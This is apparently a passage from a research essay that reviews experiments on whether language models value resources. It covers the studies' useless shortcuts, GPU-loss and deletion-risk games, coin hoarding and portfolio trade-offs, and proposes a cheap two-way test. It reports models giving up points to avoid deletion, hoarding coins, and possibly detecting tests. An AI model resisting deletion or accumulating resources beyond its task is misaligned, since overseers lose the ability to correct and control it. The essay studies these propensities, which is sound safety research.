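The version with a permitted but useless shortcut is the closest these studies come to a free offer of resources, and the models accepted only 1 time in 210, so a strong intrinsic liking is unlikely. This result is better evidence about weights than about tie-breakers. Taking a useless shortcut still requires an extra command or two and might annoy somebody, so an agent that preferred resources strictly as a tie-breaker would decline. A weighted agent would accept if the credits, multiplied by w, outweighed that small trouble, so any weight these models put on the credits must be small. The researchers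 didn't vary the amount, so we don't know whether the models would accept a million credits. Only three of the seven shortcuts involve money or computing quota, and in the budget task the credits go to the team the model is working for, so the model may not count them as its own.

### A fixed loss and a growing temptation

Other experiments keep the loss fixed and vary what the model gets in return. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues asked nine models to play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told the models the goal was to get as many points as possible. In one version, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity from 1 to 10. In another, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. Avoiding the pain or getting the pleasure always meant giving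 up exactly one point. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the three points when the pain was mild and gave up a point once the pain passed some threshold. A weight on pain easily explains this switch. Neither a strict tie-breaker nor a near-tie rule would produce it, because under both rules, whether a model accepts the loss of one point doesn't depend on how bad the pain is.

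Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up the point to avoid even the mildest pain. This fits a near-tie rule with a tolerance of at least one point, but it also fits a large weight on pain, or a model that puts avoiding pain strictly first and uses points to break ties. When the trade-off involved pleasure, they almost always took the three points. They might have put points strictly first, or valued even the greatest pleasure imaginable at slightly less than one point, or not at all. The researchers call these patterns absolute priority, which is accurate for the choices they offered. Offering a hundredth of a point instead of a whole one would have been a much stronger test of absolute priority.

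Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training is why some models always avoided pain. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, explaining that it wouldn't encourage self-harm even hypothetically. If they are right, training can produce what looks like strict priority, at least when developers train hard against a particular kind of harm. It is less clear that the models had one stable preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighed points against pain but gave points priority over pleasure. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to collecting points when the researchers changed the wording to "excruciating".

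Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used the same game with outcomes more relevant to an AI. Choosing 3 might now reduce the model's GPU capacity (the chips it runs on) or put it at risk of deletion. They tested eight models at 11 levels of severity, 50 times each.

The GPU version comes closest of these trade-off tests to measuring a preference for resources, although the model is protecting what it has instead of gaining more. On a scale from 0 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to protecting its GPUs at about 1.4, GPT-4o at about 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 6.6. GPT-5 hardly changed its choices at any level, and Claude Opus 4.1 didn't change its choices at all.

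The stakes were always one point, so each model has only one switching point, and we can't tell how large a cut would make it give up more than one point. If GPT-4o's concern for its GPUs grew in proportion to the cut, it should give up two points to avoid a cut of about 4.5 and four points to avoid one of about 9. If the concern levelled off, there might be no cut bad enough to make it give up four points.

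Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no risk of deletion, but gave up a point to avoid the risk at every level above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk until it reached about 50 per cent. Opus's behaviour looks like a rule and Sonnet's like a trade-off, but Opus might also have given deletion an ordinary but large weight. Raising the reward for accepting the risk to a thousand points would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

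A model might also protect its GPUs just to score better in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the current round was the last. The models' choices didn't change as they would have if the models were playing purely strategically, though this check had only ten answers at each level. The irregularity of the choices is a bigger worry. The researchers counted only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome as showing a clear trade-off, and 26 as showing none. The choices also had no effect on any real GPUs, and the models may well have known that.

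### Coins with no use

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let each of three Claude models move between four rooms and read the letters in them. One room held letters on the model's favourite subjects, which for Claude Opus 4 included consciousness. Another held criticism and insults, and the other two held coding problems and repetitive chores. In some sessions, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with insults. In others, it started with 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the room with insults. The researchers didn't tell the models what the coins were for.

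Without coins, Claude Sonnet 4 read an average of 9.8 letters per session in its favourite room and 2.3 in the room of insults. When the room of insults paid better, it read 2.5 in its favourite room and 4.6 in the room of insults. Opus 4 shifted less, from 4.6 to 3.6 in its favourite room and from 2.0 to 3.3 in the room of insults. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had no clear favourite to begin with, ended up repeatedly entering and leaving the best-paying room, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. In some sessions, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also collected coins without reading anything.

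This looks a lot like the maze agent's habit of collecting spare keys. If the main goal was to read favourite letters, Sonnet 4 gave up some of it for coins, which a strict tie-breaker would never cause. But the prompt only described the model as an agent reading letters, so that goal is an assumption. If any letter would do, the rooms were tied and the coins could have broken the tie. A tie doesn't explain the sessions in which a model stopped reading and just collected coins, but coins in a game usually count towards something, and the model might reasonably have assumed that these did.

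The two price lists also allow a rough check on whether the models gave coins a constant weight. In both, choosing the insults over the favourite room left the model 18 coins better off per visit, so a linear agent would care equally about the difference under both lists. But when Opus 4 had to pay, it read 6.0 letters in the favourite room and 4.0 among the insults, a much wider gap than when it could earn. A preference that levels off might explain this, because 18 coins matter less to an agent that already has 200, but so might bad arithmetic. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 didn't realise that it could pay once and stay in a room. Tagliabue and Dung ran only ten sessions for each model and price list, and both Sonnet models often got stuck in loops, so the hoarding may partly have been a malfunction.

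### Choices that the models have to live with

Most of these offers were imaginary, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could pick a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all the models most preferred questions that led to the sort of abstract reflection they write when left to themselves, and all tended to avoid questions that called for product recommendations or ethical judgments.

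The study covers none of the grid, because none of the options included resources and it did not vary what a model had to give up to get them. But it does help show whether the grid would be worth filling in, since an agent whose choices run in a circle has no single switching line to find. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer such circles. In the question experiment, the correlation between capability and the rate of circles was −0.67. Models more capable than those Keeling and colleagues used in 2024 should therefore give cleaner results in a two-way test.

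The study also found preferences that nobody seems to have trained on purpose. Developers have good reason to want models that do tedious work willingly, yet the more capable models avoided it more. This makes an unintended preference for resources a little more plausible. However, the researchers had no access to the models before this training and couldn't trace where any preference came from.

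### Risk and return

In the study with the fullest grid of risks and returns, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. They independently varied the expected return, from 2 to 18 per cent, and the standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10 to 55 per cent. For the seven models whose internal workings are public, they read the models' scores for "A" and "B" directly. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

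They then fitted a formula in which the value of a portfolio is

V = expected return − β × average squared return.

β measures aversion to risk and works much like the weight w. It was positive for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. If a portfolio has an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the return needed to offset a rise in standard deviation to 40 per cent is about 12 per cent for Qwen 3 14B (β = 0.003) and about 17 per cent for Gemma 2 9B (β = 0.008). These trade-offs give sloping lines, as a weighted preference predicts. An investor who put return strictly first would choose a return of 10.1 per cent over 10 per cent at any level of risk.

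Buchanan and Foster also tested for continuity. They moved one portfolio step by step from clearly worse than a reference portfolio to clearly better, and checked that the model's preference changed sides along the way. Every model passed every time. A sudden jump from one side to the other would also pass, so this result isn't evidence against strict priority. The formula's close fit is better evidence against it. In the seven open models, the formula explains between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the differences between scores, and a model that switched abruptly at the smallest difference in return wouldn't produce scores like that.

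The scores also show that chance can hide a weak preference. If one portfolio is better than another by one unit of V, Gemma 4 picks it 81 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, while Llama 3.1 8B picks it 51 per cent of the time. In 50 runs, Llama would seem to have no preference.

Exact ties caused more trouble, because most models strongly favoured one label when both options were the same portfolio, and some picked it nearly every time. This bias doesn't matter when the portfolios are identical, but it would ruin a test for a tie-breaker, because it could easily outweigh a faint preference for resources. Buchanan and Foster dealt with it in their other tests by presenting each pair twice with the labels swapped and averaging the results.

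Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For Gemma 4, the effect was equivalent to shifting the log-odds by about 2.7. If the model had been evenly split between the two portfolios, that shift would raise its probability of choosing one of them from 50 to 94 per cent. If it already preferred one by 8 in log-odds, the same shift against that portfolio would lower the probability only from 99.97 to 99.5 per cent, which would be hard to notice. So irrelevant options matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

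A near-tie rule wouldn't explain this, because a portfolio worse than both others doesn't change which one is best. The effect is probably a quirk of how models read a list of options, but it would still interfere with any experiment on near ties.

Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its choices matched them closely. A network can evidently learn a small weight precisely. They didn't try to teach a model strict priority, so we can't compare the two.

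All of these results come from models that answered with a single letter and had no chance to reason first. A model that did reason first might apply a rule that its immediate reaction doesn't follow. A preference for safe portfolios is also weak evidence of whether a model likes having money. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows that the two-way method works on language models.

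### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the loss to a main goal and the amount of resources on offer. Developers also publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the preference tests in three recent Claude cards cover only harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These experiments therefore don't show whether any model's switching line for resources is flat or sloping, or whether any model has such a line.

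The experiment wouldn't be expensive. Ten losses and ten gains, with 50 runs of each combination, come to 5,000 answers per model, and Mikaelson and colleagues already collected 3,300 per model for their game. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 agent runs would cost about $300. At that rate, the experiment might cost about $900 per model even if each answer required a full agent run.

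Existing experiments already contain most parts of this design. The model could do real work, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and M could be the share of automatic checks that its work passes. The rules could permit it to keep spare credits that have no use in the task, as in the version of *Instrumental Choices* with the useless shortcut. The experimenter would swap the order of the options and include offers with no loss and offers with no gain.

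Large gains are hard to test. A model might believe that it can keep 500 cloud credits, but if someone offers it a billion dollars for failing one check, it will probably realise that it is being tested, and its answer may show only what it thinks the tester wants to see. Small gains, however, can't distinguish a linear preference from a bounded one, and neither can training. With w = 0.000001, 500 credits are worth 0.0005 points, far less than the random variation in any model's work.
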